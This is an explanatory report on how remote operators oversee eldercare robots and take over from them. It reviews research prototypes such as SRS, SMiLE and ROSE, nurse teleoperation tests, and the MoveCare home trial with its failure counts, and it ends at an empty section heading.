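# Remote oversight of eldercare robots and the handover between robot and human control

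## What is remote oversight of a care robot?

Remote oversight of a care robot means that people in one place watch over a robot that helps an older person in another, and step in when the robot cannot manage alone. The robot may carry things, give reminders, monitor the person's health or put her in touch with others. In this report, "resident" means the older person, whether she lives in her own flat or in a care home. An organisation called a remote oversight service employs the operators, who watch the robot and can instruct it or take control of it.

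Suppose an 84-year-old woman sends her robot to fetch a novel from the shelf in the next room. The robot finds the shelf but cannot identify the book, because its software has only a photograph of the front cover and only the spine is showing. It stops and sends a help request, a call for a human to decide or act, to an oversight centre in another town. An operator there opens the camera picture, reads the spines and clicks on the right one. The robot then plans its own grip, takes the book down and brings it back. The operator's part takes perhaps forty seconds. The European research project SRS built a prototype for errands much like this.

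A semi-autonomous robot like this one does part of a task alone and relies on a person for the rest. Each transfer of control between robot and operator, in either direction, is a handover, and the errand had two. The errand also depended on several conditions that might not have held. The software recognized that it had no match, whereas a worse program might have chosen a similar-looking book. An operator was free, the camera picture was sharp enough to read, and the resident did not mind a stranger looking at her shelves.

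*Teleskoop*, the final report by the Berlin university hospital Charité on a trial of a remotely operated robot in private homes, draws on earlier literature to make the case for sharing control between robot and human. According to the report, homes are too irregular for a robot to be safe and reliable entirely by itself, while pure remote control is slow and ties a carer to a complicated interface. Shared control would combine human flexibility with the robot's precision and round-the-clock availability. The Charité trial did not test this combination, because care staff operated the robot remotely.

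### What the robot can do to a person

Care robots come in many shapes, but what a robot can do to the person beside it is a better guide to risk than its shape.

Some care robots can only talk and give reminders. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) mentions ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop companion. WNOZ's *«Echt rührend»* features Max, an assistant robot that asks residents of a German care home about their favourite dishes and supports memory exercises. A wrong medication reminder from such a device could do real harm, but there is often time for someone to notice the mistake.

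Other robots also move around. Lovot, one of two robots in a Singapore study of about 70 older people, is just under knee height and moves on wheels, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*. This group also includes telepresence robots, which let a distant person make a video call and drive around the room, and the wheeled Stretch robot on trial in New Hampshire when it does its simpler jobs. A moving robot can bump into a resident or stop where she might trip over it. ABC News points out that a humanoid robot that falls over is also a danger to anyone who cannot get out of its way.

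Other robots handle objects. Global Times describes a wheeled humanoid that delivers supplies, folds clothes and tidies tabletops at the Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China. Some machines support, move or press on the body. Lower-limb exoskeletons, which strap to the legs and add force to each step, are already used in Chinese care facilities, and researchers have built robots that help carers lift people.

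Mistakes are more dangerous when a care robot handles objects or lifts people, partly because hot soup and human weight can injure, and partly because stopping may not be safe. The condition a robot goes into when it cannot continue is called its safe state. For a talking robot, or a slow one on wheels, this can usually be standing still and waiting for a human. But a robot that stops while holding a full pan of hot soup over someone's lap leaves that person at risk of a burn. If it stops halfway through lifting a woman out of bed, she is left hanging, and the operator who answers the help request is in another town and cannot physically support her.

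Residents seem to arrive at a similar ranking once they have tried a robot. In the Charité trial, four people each had a humanoid called Robody in their homes for five days. Afterwards, their support for having it wash or dress them fell. Their support for having it cook or do laundry also fell, because they had seen how much dexterity those tasks take. One participant complained that the robot could not safely pick up a 1.5-litre bottle. Interest in medication reminders and checks of vital signs held steady or rose. Four people, all with fairly light care needs, cannot show what older people in general want, but unlike most survey respondents, they were judging from experience.

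### How much the human controls

Teleoperation is the general word for controlling a robot from a distance. It covers anything from choosing a destination to moving the arm, so the operator's share of the work varies widely. The operator and the robot could have divided the book errand in four ways.

Under direct control, the operator watches, decides and moves the robot herself. To fetch a book, for example, she uses a joystick or a virtual-reality headset to drive the robot to the shelf and guide its hand to the book's spine. Devanthro, the Munich company that makes Robody, once described its robot this way. Its undated customer flyer, *Altern im Komfort des eigenen Zuhauses*, says that the robot never acts on its own and that care staff always steer it. Direct control takes one person's full attention per robot and needs a good connection. If the system lets the operator feel the force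 of the robot's grip, a delay in that signal causes trouble because, according to Charité, people find it hard to tell the delay from the machine's mechanical properties.

When the operator chooses among actions, the robot's software does more. It offers candidates, such as the four spines in the illustration, and the operator picks one. When she approves a plan, the software does more still: it proposes the route, the grip and the way back, and she accepts or refuses the whole plan. Her judgement is then only as good as the picture she has, since a plan can look sensible when the cat is lying just out of frame.

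In the lightest degree of oversight, the robot acts without asking permission, and the operator watches and stops it if something looks wrong. This may well be the hardest job to do properly, though it sounds like the easiest, because a stop helps only if it comes before the harm, and the operator may have been watching an uneventful picture for an hour.

As oversight shifts from direct control to watching and stopping the robot, each robot needs less of the operator's effort, which is the commercial attraction, but the resident depends more on the software being right. In *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures*, the consultancy ABI Research uses "teleoperation" for real-time control and "telecommand" for occasional direction of a partly autonomous robot. It advises robot companies to sell teleoperation as a premium guarantee of safety and uptime, and to rely on telecommand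 to reduce operators' workload. One robot can move between degrees of oversight within a single errand. Devanthro now says that AI controls its Robody robot for routine chores such as cleaning and laundry, while human operators use virtual reality to control it for other tasks. Any human act that changes what the robot does is an intervention, whether or not the robot sent a help request first.

### What the operators are there for

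Two services could both advertise round-the-clock monitoring and sell quite different things.

In one kind of service, an operator connects only when something goes wrong, such as when the robot gets stuck or its sensors detect a possible fall. Devanthro's web page for care organisations, *Care sector*, describes a service like this, in which software detects emergencies and care staff log in at once to assess the situation and coordinate support. Devanthro promises a rapid response there but doesn't give a time in minutes.

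In another kind of remote oversight, a carer logs in at an agreed time, drives the robot to the person, talks, leads some exercises and logs out. Home trials have tested this form more directly than any other. ICT&health's *Zorgrobots vergroten welzijn en zelfvertrouwen ouderen* reports on a University of Nottingham study in which volunteers from the charity Age UK Bristol visited older people through telepresence robots two or three times a week for six weeks. The volunteers were trained to use the technology and to guide a personal exercise programme safely. Participants became slightly less frail and more confident about going out. Because the visits combined company, exercise and a robot, these gains cannot be credited to the robot alone. The Charité participants liked the regular check-ins and particularly valued the operators' punctuality.

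Technical monitoring covers the robot itself. A technician watches battery charge, network connection, motor temperatures and software faults, perhaps for hundreds of robots, and may never see a resident. These readings can all be normal even when a resident has fallen in the bathroom.

The difference between booked visits and emergencies affects both staffing and how to interpret the evidence. Managers can schedule booked visits, but emergencies are unpredictable, so someone has to be left partly idle to respond to them. Even a successful trial of booked visits therefore gives little idea of whether anyone would answer an emergency at three in the morning.

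An emergency-alarm service, also known as telecare, is a call centre that answers alerts from pendants, pull cords and fall sensors in older people's homes, including at night. These services are much older than remote oversight of care robots. Typically the resident presses a button, a voice line opens, and a call handler asks what has happened and then rings a relative, a local responder or an ambulance.

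A district of Hefei, in eastern China, runs a similar service without the pendant. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. If a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker gets an alert by phone. Family members, community workers and local officials form three tiers of response. The system produces about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks. The district's official did not say how many were real emergencies.

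Remote oversight of robots borrows much from alarm services: the staffed desk, the list of people to call, and the dependence on somebody nearby who can visit. A robot also lets the person at the desk look around the room and perhaps do something in it. But a robot can knock someone over, so its operator has to watch the machine as well as the resident, while an alarm centre has only the resident to watch. Findings from alarm services carry over to robots by analogy, and the analogy is better for staffing and dispatch than for anything that involves control.

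### What is in use in late 2026

The care robots that journalists describe in daily use mostly work where staff are in the same building. The clearest example is a city eldercare station in Beijing's Ronghua subdistrict, which opened on 12 March 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches World's First Senior Care Station Equipped with Robots* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*, an article from China Daily, counts 43 robots deployed there since, including a pancake machine and a chess-playing arm. A private company manages the centre with local government money, and people supervise the machines on the spot, although the headline calls the centre robot-run. A rehabilitation therapist says one colleague can run three or four robots at once for routine treatments, and the supplier of the exoskeletons keeps a full-time therapist there to help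 visitors put them on. Because staff at the centre can walk across the room and hear a visitor cry out, that ratio is weak evidence for how many robots an operator could manage from another town.

Officials said that the station had withdrawn about 10 of the 43 robots for changes after feedback from users. Nearly a quarter is a large share within months of opening, but it doesn't measure how often robots failed dangerously. The Straits Times describes only one removal in detail, that of a humanoid modelled on the poet Su Dongpo. It cost over 600,000 yuan, and the station removed it after a few days because almost nobody used it. Massage robots, by contrast, are fully booked. Visitors most often request a robot for close physical assistance, but such robots are not yet in wide use, and the firm that supplies the station's robots says developers are most cautious about this kind of assistance.

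Devanthro has the closest thing to a commercial eldercare service with a staffed remote centre. Munich Startup's *Devanthro*, a company profile, claims that a Robody began caring for a person with dementia at home in January 2026 and that the company offers the service with Germany's largest care providers, but it gives no numbers for either claim. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the company still plans to validate its handover between AI and human and its commercial model under a 2026 funding call. It aims to move from one operator per robot to one operator for many, who would intervene only on request. The published evidence on Robody in homes covers 23 days, according to Hannover Messe's *Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time* (2025), all from the project with Charité. Staff at 1X can also remotely steer the company's household humanoid,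 NEO, but it is a general consumer product, not a care service.

Operators will probably be needed for a while. Alexander König, a robotics professor at the Technical University of Munich, told the German broadcaster ntv that he does not expect the big breakthrough for humanoids before 2036 (*In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht*, 2026). Yet no commercial eldercare service with a staffed remote centre appears to have published, in English or German, how often its robots need help or how fast its operators respond. Services that report only in Japanese, Korean or Chinese may have done so.

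## How does a monitoring centre take over from a robot?

The fullest published account of a centre taking over from a care robot is more than ten years old. It comes from SRS ("Multi-Role Shadow Robotic System for Independent Living"), the European research project that built a prototype for the book errand. The project ran from February 2010 to April 2013, according to *Requirement specification of future remotely control service robot for home care* (Garcia, Facal and colleagues, 2013). The SRS engineers wrote software for Care-O-bot 3, an existing robot made by the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation. The robot has a wheeled base that can move in any direction, one arm with seven joints, a three-fingered gripper, and a tray from which the resident takes what it brings.

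In *Design of the Human-Robot Interaction for a Semi-Autonomous Service Robot*, Mast, Burmester and colleagues (2015) chose three jobs for the robot: fetching things, helping in an emergency, and carrying heavy objects or getting hard-to-reach ones. They expected it to get stuck fairly often because flats are cramped and people keep moving chairs, so most of the design is about who helps the robot and with what tools.

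### Who gets the call

The resident starts an errand from a smartphone, and the robot tries to do it alone. (An early version asked the resident to point out an object that the robot could not find, but the designers removed this step after residents questioned why an intelligent robot would need it.) If the robot gets stuck, it calls a relative or friend who has a tablet. The tablet shows the robot's camera picture and its position on a floor plan. The helper can tap the plan to send the robot somewhere, have it grasp an object it knows, or teach it a new one, but cannot steer the arm freely.

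If no relative is available, or the problem is too hard to solve using the tablet, the robot contacts a centre where trained operators are on duty day and night. They can use any degree of control, including, in rare cases, full manual control of the arm.

Relatives come before professionals because older people preferred it. Pigini, Facal and colleagues (2012), in *The Proof of Concept of a Shadow Robotic System for Independent Living*, showed sketches of the planned service to 63 people in Italy, Spain and Germany: 30 frail older people with an average age of 83, 23 family members, five therapists and five employees of emergency call centres. The older people preferred help from family, but accepted a round-the-clock centre as a last option because they knew that a son or daughter might be out of reach when something happened. Family members also had a reason to want the centre, since earlier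 interviews had shown that relatives with weekday jobs had little time left for care.

In one of the sketches, an 84-year-old widow wakes up too dizzy to fetch her blood pressure medicine. She presses a button, and her son, who is at work, sends the robot to the kitchen for the medicine and a glass of water. This depends on the son answering, and neither Pigini and colleagues nor Mast and colleagues say how long the robot should keep trying to reach a relative before it contacts the centre. A ten-minute wait could matter a great deal to a woman who feels faint, even if it would hardly matter when the robot is only fetching a book.

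SRS partly dealt with this by letting the resident bypass the queue. The main menu on her phone has a separate emergency call, which goes to an operator with medical training. In the SRS project's own summary, a resident who has fallen calls from a device on her body, and the operator talks to her by video and drives the robot over to see how badly she is hurt. But this depends on the resident making the call. When the robot asks for help, its request goes to the family first by default. A robot that found her unconscious would need a rule for skipping that step, and the published design does not include one.

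Participants in Pigini and colleagues' study also rated emergency help among the most useful functions, with an average of 4.5 out of 5, just behind monitoring the resident's situation at 4.6. Fetching and carrying got 3.6 and preparing food 2.4. But the published tests of the operators' workstation focused almost entirely on finding objects, driving the robot and grasping things.

### Why alarm-centre staff seemed suitable

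*User-centered design of a dynamic-autonomy remote interaction concept for manipulation-capable robots* (Mast, Burmester and colleagues, 2012) draws on visits to emergency-alarm and telemedicine centres, where the SRS researchers watched how staff worked. They concluded that the existing staff could operate the robots after some training.

Pigini and colleagues interviewed five call-centre employees in Germany. People in this job have often trained as nurses, doctors' assistants or case managers. They work with several screens and programs, and they know the alarm buttons and locating devices that older people use. Most of those interviewed believed they could operate the robot. They also thought its camera would be useful for seeing whether a caller was bleeding, lying on the floor or having a seizure.

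All this makes alarm centres a sensible place to start, but that judgement is based on visits and a handful of interviews, and people's belief that they could steer a robot is weak evidence that they can. In *Teleoperating Assistive Robots*, Materna, Španěl and colleagues describe five evaluations of the workstation with 81 people in all. Only one recruited working teleassistants. The seven who took part clicked through static screens that imitated the software and found 18 usability problems, which was useful to the designers, but they never moved a robot. Materna and colleagues describe the people who later moved one simply as non-experts.

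### One intervention from start to finish

Suppose the resident has sent the robot for a book, but the software fails to pick it out. Books on a shelf are hard to pick out because the shelf and other books surround them. The robot sends a help request, which appears in a list at the upper left of the operator's screen. Any operator in the centre can take it. An operator already working on another robot's problem can switch between the two while one of the robots is crossing a flat.

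Before the operator does anything to the robot, she speaks with the resident by audio or video, and the resident decides whether to give her access. The line stays open for the whole intervention so the resident can ask what is going on or object. The operator also has a page of notes about the resident's health, medication and living situation.

Another panel lists the steps of the errand and marks the failed one with a red cross. The workstation switches on the tools for that kind of problem and gives the operator written instructions. Most of her screen shows a three-dimensional picture of the flat, which the robot builds from its sensor data as it moves around.

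She drives the robot to a good position in front of the shelf. It then leans forward, turns its camera, lifts its tray and moves its arm into a starting position. If the picture contains specks that are not really there, she deletes them, because the software would otherwise plan the arm's path around them. She then marks the book by drawing a rectangle over it in the video picture. The software turns the rectangle into a three-dimensional box, which she adjusts until it fits.

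Next she chooses where the gripper should go, using a 3D mouse, which is a knob she can push, tilt and twist. The mouse moves a virtual arm on the screen while the real one stays still. The virtual arm is green when the real one could reach that position, and red when the position is out of reach or the arm would hit something.

The software plans a path for the arm and plays it as an animation. The operator can replay it from different angles to check whether the arm would pass too close to a vase or a person. If she doesn't like the plan, she can ask for another. Once she approves a plan, the real arm moves, and she can stop it at any time.

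The operator picks a grip setting from a list, which includes one for a full drinks carton. The fingers have touch sensors, and each joint stops closing when the force reaches the limit for that setting. She then moves the arm over the tray, where the gripper opens. After checking that the book has landed there, she puts the arm in a safe position and gives control back. The robot resumes the errand and takes the book to the resident. The operator can also hand back control earlier, once she has solved the main problem, and let the robot try again.

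This takes much more work than clicking on the right spine and leaving the grip to the robot, but it gives the operator time to think, since nothing moves until she has looked at the plan. Materna and colleagues say that this removes the problems caused by network delay. That seems right for precision, because the robot carries out the movement by itself, but not for stopping. If the resident leans into the arm's path after the operator has approved the plan, the picture has to reach the operator and her command has to travel back before the arm stops.

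In the later laboratory tests, people nearly always solved the problems the researchers gave them, and an hour of simulator training was enough. Half of the 28 participants in the last experiment used 3D glasses. The glasses made those participants clearly faster at positioning the gripper, but the differences for marking objects and driving were not statistically significant. The evidence on gripping is weaker because Materna and colleagues tried the touch-sensitive grip only in informal experiments, where they found that success depended partly on the operator's experience. Neither they nor Mast and colleagues give a typical time for a whole intervention, which a centre would need to plan its shifts.

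### When the operator moves the arm herself

An SRS operator mostly approves movements. Three other research teams gave the operator more direct control of the arm, for quite different reasons.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) spent years working on how to steer robots in space, and it applied the same methods to care in a system called SMiLE. The system includes Justin, a humanoid robot, and EDAN, a wheelchair robot. According to DLR's *The SMiLE Control Center for Robotic Tele-Healthcare Assistance*, an assistant in one control centre can operate robots in different parts of Bavaria through a force-feedback station called HUG. When she moves her hand, the robot's hand follows, and she feels resistance when it touches something.

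*Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* (Hulin, Panzirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways for control to pass to the operator in SMiLE. The robot can ask for help, the resident can ask for a human, or, in an emergency, the operator can take over at once and act before the ambulance arrives. In software, the robot always follows commands about where its hand should be, and a takeover only changes whether the autonomous program or the operator sends them. The same approach lets one force-feedback station work with robots whose arms are built differently.

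Hulin and colleagues report that the switch is seamless and that the force feedback can stay stable despite a delay on the line. Delayed feedback can otherwise make a robot arm swing or shake. But these are engineering results, and their account of SMiLE mentions no participants, timed tasks or success rates, so it does not show whether a telecare worker could do anything useful at the station.

The Dutch robot ROSE was built around manual control, with autonomy added later to make the operator's job easier. Van Osch, Bera and colleagues report in *Tele-operated service robots for household and care* on tests from the spring of 2011 in an unoccupied flat in Waalre, which the team had furnished for an older person. The operators, three employees of the home-care organization ZuidZorg, had six household tasks, from finding a person in the flat to heating a ready meal in a microwave.

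All three could turn on a light, find a person and move a chair out of the way. They managed parts of the other tasks, opening the fridge and the microwave, picking up a milk carton and a jar, and pouring M&Ms instead of milk from one cup into another. They could not work a door handle safely, because the gripper slipped off it, and they could not pick anything up from the floor. The last failure is notable because picking up dropped objects is one of the more obvious reasons for an older person living alone to want a robot.

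ROSE also provides a rough comparison between steering by hand and giving the robot commands. In a timed trial, operators had to drive the robot from the hallway to the kitchen, take something out of the fridge and put it on the living-room table. One operator took 11 minutes and 7 seconds by hand. With automatic driving and grasping, she took 7:28 and then 5:07, although the times for the separate stages add up to only 6:28 and 4:57. Most of the time saved in her first automatic run came from taking the object out of the fridge, which took under one minute instead of over five. A second operator, who had only the automatic functions, finished in 3:55 and 3:13.

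It is hard to know how much of this was due to the automation. Operator 1 did the manual run first and never repeated it, so she had more practice by the time she used the automatic functions, as van Osch and colleagues acknowledge. Still, practice alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop at the fridge.

The third team, Gliesche, Krick and colleagues (2020), deliberately left out autonomy. In *Kinesthetic Device vs. Keyboard/Mouse*, they cite strong reservations in Germany about autonomous robots in care, and they treated controlling robots remotely as an acceptable first step. Travel was another reason. Home-care nurses in Germany drive an average of six minutes to reach a client, and 11 in rural areas, sometimes for a task as small as picking up a remote control that has fallen out of bed.

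Researchers fixed a robot arm beside a bed in a model flat in Oldenburg and asked 25 nurses to operate it from another room. One task was to pick up a remote control from the bedside table and put it on the bed. The other was to line up the camera on the gripper with a printed target, as the nurses would if a relative had noticed a sore and wanted a professional to look at it. Each nurse did both tasks twice with a keyboard and mouse, and twice with a Novint Falcon, a specialized 3D controller.

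Of 200 attempts, 192 succeeded, and every nurse completed each task at least once. Each nurse's best attempts averaged about 55 seconds with the Falcon and 71 with the keyboard and mouse, though the nurses succeeded slightly more often with the keyboard and mouse. They found turning the camera harder than moving it, and often lost sight of the target or did not know which way to rotate. Taking a minute to put a remote control within someone's reach compares well with a six-minute drive. But the arm could only reach about 85 centimetres, and the object was always in the same place, so a nurse working in a real bedroom would probably need longer and would sometimes have to drive there anyway.

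### What the designs assume about staff, network and resident

The test results are fairly encouraging about whether a beginner can learn to operate a robot. The nurses in Oldenburg had nine minutes of practice with each device, and on average they spent less than three hours of their working day at a computer. The ROSE operators were regular computer users and had two mornings of training besides the test sessions. Training for SRS took an hour. None of these studies tested whether people could still operate the robot months later, or at night with several requests waiting.

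Who should operate the robot also depends on what they have to judge. Picking out a book takes no medical knowledge, so SRS could leave it to a relative. Examining a sore does take medical knowledge, and Gliesche and colleagues had experienced nurses in mind, including some who can no longer do the physical work of nursing. A service that offers both kinds of help will need either nurses for every request or a way to sort the requests.

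The teams made very different assumptions about the network. The SRS team expected a poor connection, so its software sent only the parts of the 3D picture that had changed, which cut the data by 65% in a test run. It also resent the whole picture every few updates in case something had been lost. SMiLE's designers concentrated on keeping the force feedback stable when signals arrive late.

Before the fourth ROSE test session, the operators worked in the room next to the robot, where they could hear it. For the fourth, they worked from Veldhoven, a nearby town, and the team installed a dedicated fibre-optic line. The published times come from one of the earlier sessions, so they do not show how fast operators worked from another town. The team had trouble with the WiFi in both setups. In Oldenburg, all the operators' computers were on the same local network as the robot, and Gliesche and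 colleagues excluded network delay from their study.

The weakest assumptions are about the resident. SRS requires the resident to answer a call, understand what the operator wants to do and agree to it. That works for a task like fetching a book. After a fall or a stroke, she may not be able to answer, and Mast and colleagues describe no exception to the rule that she has to let the operator in. SMiLE solves that problem by allowing the operator to take over immediately in an emergency, but this also lets someone enter a home uninvited.

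The other two studies hardly involved a resident. Nobody lived in the flat where ROSE was tested, although the robot once gave a TV remote control to a person there. In Oldenburg, nobody was in the room with the arm, so the nurses could not hurt anyone. That was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves out the hardest part of the job, since a real resident moves, gets frightened, and may reach for the remote control just as the gripper does.

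Gliesche and colleagues asked the nurses what else they would use such a system for. The most common suggestion, from 11 nurses, was moving patients or helping them get up. Eight suggested food and drink, and five suggested washing and body care. So the nurses mostly wanted help with work that involves touching the person, which these studies cover least.

### What came after SRS

The SRS project tested the parts of its system separately. Older people tried the smartphone in their own homes in Germany and Italy, and relatives tried the tablet in real flats. The project tested the operators' workstation only with mock-ups, in simulation and in model flats. Nobody ran all the parts together as a service, with a robot kept in someone's home, relatives who were sometimes busy, and a centre that had to answer at night. Mast and colleagues suggested a long-term study in people's flats as a next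 step.

The plans at the time of funding had been more ambitious. According to CORDIS, the system was to be tested at a care centre in San Sebastián and another centre in Milan, and Hewlett-Packard and other companies were to develop it for a worldwide market. This description does not show whether the plans were carried out.

Project SANDRo has since used the same basic arrangement. HispaRob's undated page *Robot assistance teleoperation and telepresence in project SANDRo* describes a robot called TIAGo on trial in several European care centres and test facilities. When someone calls or an alert goes off, an operator in a support centre takes over, speaks to the resident by voice and video, and then uses a force-feedback cockpit for tasks such as picking up an object from the floor. The project combines the support centre of SRS with the sense of touch of SMiLE, and attempts the job that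 ROSE failed at.

Devanthro plans a similar arrangement for Robody, with operators who step in only on request. The company would start with better object recognition than the SRS team had, so a book on a shelf may no longer be much of an obstacle. Before it begins operating, a commercial service would still have to decide how long to wait for a relative and what the operator may do when the resident doesn't answer.

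## What goes wrong when care robots are left in real homes?

Mast and colleagues suggested leaving a robot in people's flats for a long time. A later European project, MoveCare, did so with a much simpler machine than Care-O-bot 3. Its robot, Giraff-X, drives around, looks for the resident and talks to her, but its jobs don't involve picking anything up. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) describes how it fared in the homes of ten people in Milan and in Badajoz, in western Spain, between September 2019 and April 2020.

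The robot spends most of the day on its charger. Software in the cloud decides when to send it to the resident, usually to remind her of something, ask her to step on a scale, or test her memory with a question. Motion sensors in the rooms indicate roughly where she is. Without anyone steering it, the robot drives there, searches the other rooms if it doesn't find her, speaks, waits for an answer and goes back to the charger.

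These homes were favourable for robots. Participants had to be over 65, live alone and have no cognitive impairment, and flats with pets, rugs or stairs did not qualify. The robots also stayed out of bathrooms for privacy and safety, so they could not have reached anyone who fell there.

Residents in the ten homes used the robots for a total of 132 weeks, at least ten weeks each. An earlier conference paper on the same trial, *What is my robot doing?* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2021), reports 13 robots and more than 180 weeks. The later analysis leaves out four of the 14 people the project recruited, which probably explains most of the difference. Two of them had a poor internet connection. A third, aged 92, kept his system off throughout, and the fourth lived in an assisted-living facility whose managers switched the robot off when the pandemic began. Leaving out only the robot that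 nobody used would give the conference paper's count of 13.

The weeks are harder to account for because the other three homes would have to make up nearly 50 of them, yet one of those residents dropped out and another started a week before lockdown. The 2022 paper also omits about two weeks of downtime for each of three robots that needed replacing, but it does not reconcile the two totals.

The exclusions make the robots look more dependable than they were. One of the two residents with bad connections reported that the system wasn't working and left the trial. The other had a robot that could hardly move for the whole period. A commercial service would have to count both as failures, even if the internet provider was at fault.

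### What the supervisors could see

Technicians and carers watched the robots through a web page that Luperto and colleagues call the Monitoring and Logging System. For each home, it showed a list of events and a map with the robot's position, its battery charge, where it was heading, the state of every sensor, and the room the resident was probably in. The system also saved its state every half hour, so a technician could replay a particular afternoon at up to 20 times normal speed.

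Luperto and colleagues do not list a camera image among this page's contents. To drive the robot, a carer had to use a separate control page and get the resident's permission. Supervisors therefore saw the software's estimates of where the robot and the resident were, and these were sometimes wrong.

The supervisors in Milan were researchers who had helped design the system, while those in Badajoz were outside contractors who had received only a couple of briefings. The contractors relied heavily on the web page, especially at first, and later said it had been essential. Their experience is modest evidence that people can learn to supervise a robot they did not build.

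Residents often noticed problems themselves. They contacted the technical team and described what the robot had done, and a technician replayed the events, explained them to the resident and, if necessary, changed the software. Luperto and colleagues publish a partial list of 20 problems and about 40 remedies. About four-fifths of the remedies came from residents' feedback during the trial, and the rest came from earlier tests.

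This happened despite earlier testing. In the laboratory, driving, docking and speech recognition had all worked well over 90% of the time. The team had then put a robot in a furnished Milan flat for nine days and given it about a month's worth of work. Only three of its 116 tasks needed a manual rescue, but it also failed to dock with its charger 22 times. Seven residents of a Spanish care facility also tried the system, and the team adjusted the robot's speed in response to their comments.

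### One bad night

Early in the trial, a microphone in one Milan flat falsely detected a call for help at midnight. The software keeps the robot still at night except in emergencies, so the robot set off to find the resident and check on him. He was in bed with the door closed. After searching for about half an hour, the robot got stuck behind a half-closed door in another room and asked aloud for help.

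That woke him. He found the robot, cancelled the task and went back to bed, leaving it where it was. Two hours later its battery was nearly empty and it called out again, so he got up and took it back to its charger. In the morning he contacted the technicians, who replayed the night and told him what had happened.

The web page displayed events as they occurred, but Luperto and colleagues do not mention anyone acting on them before the resident got in touch. The alarm was false, and he only lost sleep. If he had fallen behind that bedroom door, the outcome might have been much worse. In the published procedure, the robot finds the resident and confirms the request before a phone call alerts a carer. There is no mention of what happens if the robot cannot reach him.

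### How often the robots failed

Luperto and colleagues counted outcomes for three similar kinds of task: reminders, weigh-ins and memory questions. The software requested 1,539 of these. The robots completed 1,130, tried and failed at 177, and did not carry out the other 232.

The paper's 86% success rate excludes 232 of the tasks that the software requested. With those included, the rate is 73%. Luperto and colleagues regard the omitted tasks as a good result, because the system recognized that conditions were unsuitable and rescheduled them. That is reasonable for the almost 5% of tasks that did not happen because the resident was out. It is less convincing for the 7% or so that did not happen because the system was offline, either because the resident had switched it off or because the internet had failed, since a reminder to take heart medicine may not be able to wait a day the way a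 weigh-in can.

The choice between counting only attempted tasks and counting all intended tasks matters even more for single homes. One robot in Milan failed only one of the 56 tasks it attempted, the best record of the ten robots. But it did not carry out another 61 tasks, so the resident received fewer than half of the intended tasks.

Most failures happened late in the task, after the robot had located the resident. In about 10% of attempts, it could not reach her because she had moved, it had come too close to an obstacle, or it had lost track of its own position. In another 1.5%, it could not talk to her or understand her answer. It never found her in 1.5% of attempts. Single searches failed much more often, 209 times out of 869, but the robot could search more than once during a task.

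The failed tasks also took longer. When a robot did not find the resident where the sensors had located her, it searched room by room, which rarely worked and gave it more chances to get stuck or run down its battery. Luperto and colleagues concluded that it should stop searching sooner and try again later.

The robots lost track of their position 455 times, or about once per hour of driving. Their recovery software usually failed, and the robot then had to ask the resident for help. Each day, a hundred robots with the same record would fail about 19 tasks and lose their position about 49 times. These figures are only a rough guide to an oversight centre's workload, because MoveCare's residents did much of the recovery work themselves.

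None of the robots hit a resident or damaged the furniture in almost 14 kilometres of driving, partly because the team had made them slow and cautious. This also made them get stuck more often. The trade-off seems good in a home where someone can clear the way, but it would be worse where the resident cannot get out of bed.

The robots were idle 98% of the time, and most of the critical problems that residents reported began during those periods. For instance, a robot would lose contact with its charger, or the power or internet would go off. Such problems can happen in the middle of the night, but developers put most of their effort into what a robot does while it is working.

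### What the robot detects and what it misses

These counts give little information about how an operator would have found out about each failure. That depends on what the robot itself detects, and MoveCare's examples of this are more useful than its statistics.

Sometimes the robot detects that it has failed and asks for help, but this works only if someone is at home. After three unsuccessful attempts to dock, Giraff-X asked the resident to move any obstacle, push it to the charger or contact a technician. If nobody responded, it kept trying until its battery fell below 10%, then switched itself off. One woman returned after a few days away to find her robot switched off in the middle of a room. It had lost contact with its charger and couldn't dock again because docking relies on a camera and the flat was completely dark. The team later had robots in this situation send a last message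 to the rest of the system before shutting down.

A silent failure is harder to catch because the robot appears to be working normally. In the clearest case, the microphone registered a false call for help, and the robot responded as it should to a real one. A fault in the scheduling software made some robots carry out several similar tasks in a row, though they may have performed each one properly. The team also traced robots' movements in empty flats partly to a faulty sensor.

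Position errors can also go unnoticed. One robot's recorded routes place it between two rooms, where it cannot have been. Luperto and colleagues had no independent record of where the robots were, so a supervisor looking at the map would have seen the same mistake. The total of 455 presumably covers only the times when the software detected that a robot was lost.

In other cases the robot worked as designed, but the resident thought it had broken. The first version of the weigh-in asked people to step on the scale before breakfast, in their pyjamas. The software could not check whether they had already eaten or dressed, and several residents complained about being asked to do something impossible. The team changed the wording so that the robot just asked them to weigh themselves.

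The memory questions caused more alarm. *Exploring the Viability of Socially Assistive Robots for At-Home Cognitive Monitoring* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2024) explains that they were meant to help detect early cognitive decline. Some asked what day it was, on the pretext that the robot needed help with its settings. Others asked residents what the person in the next seat had been wearing on their last bus journey. Clinicians considered these open questions important, but residents often rang or wrote to say that the robot had "gone insane", and the team dropped them. If a puzzled resident answered a question, it may still have been recorded as a success.

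Residents also mistook correct behaviour for faults. The man whose robot had woken him at midnight reported a few days later that it was standing motionless in his room. It had stopped because he was keeping an eye on it and standing in its path to the charger. Once the technicians explained this to him and others, people moved out of the way and stopped worrying. The best remedy in this case was to talk to the residents, which an operator can do, rather than to update the software.

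Finally, robots can meet situations their designers did not plan for. The designers had planned and tested separate responses for false calls for help, residents the robot could not reach, and night-time, but had not tested all three together. That combination never came up in the preliminary trials. They had also assumed a stable internet connection, but found that they could not rely on one in people's homes. They added ways for the robot to check the connection, warn the resident and return to its charger, but these did not fully solve the problem.

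One incident can go through several of these stages. On the bad night, the false call was a silent failure, the robot wasn't designed for the combination of events, and it reported getting stuck. An operator who received only that report would have sent someone to move a door without knowing about the earlier problems.

### Did supervision help?

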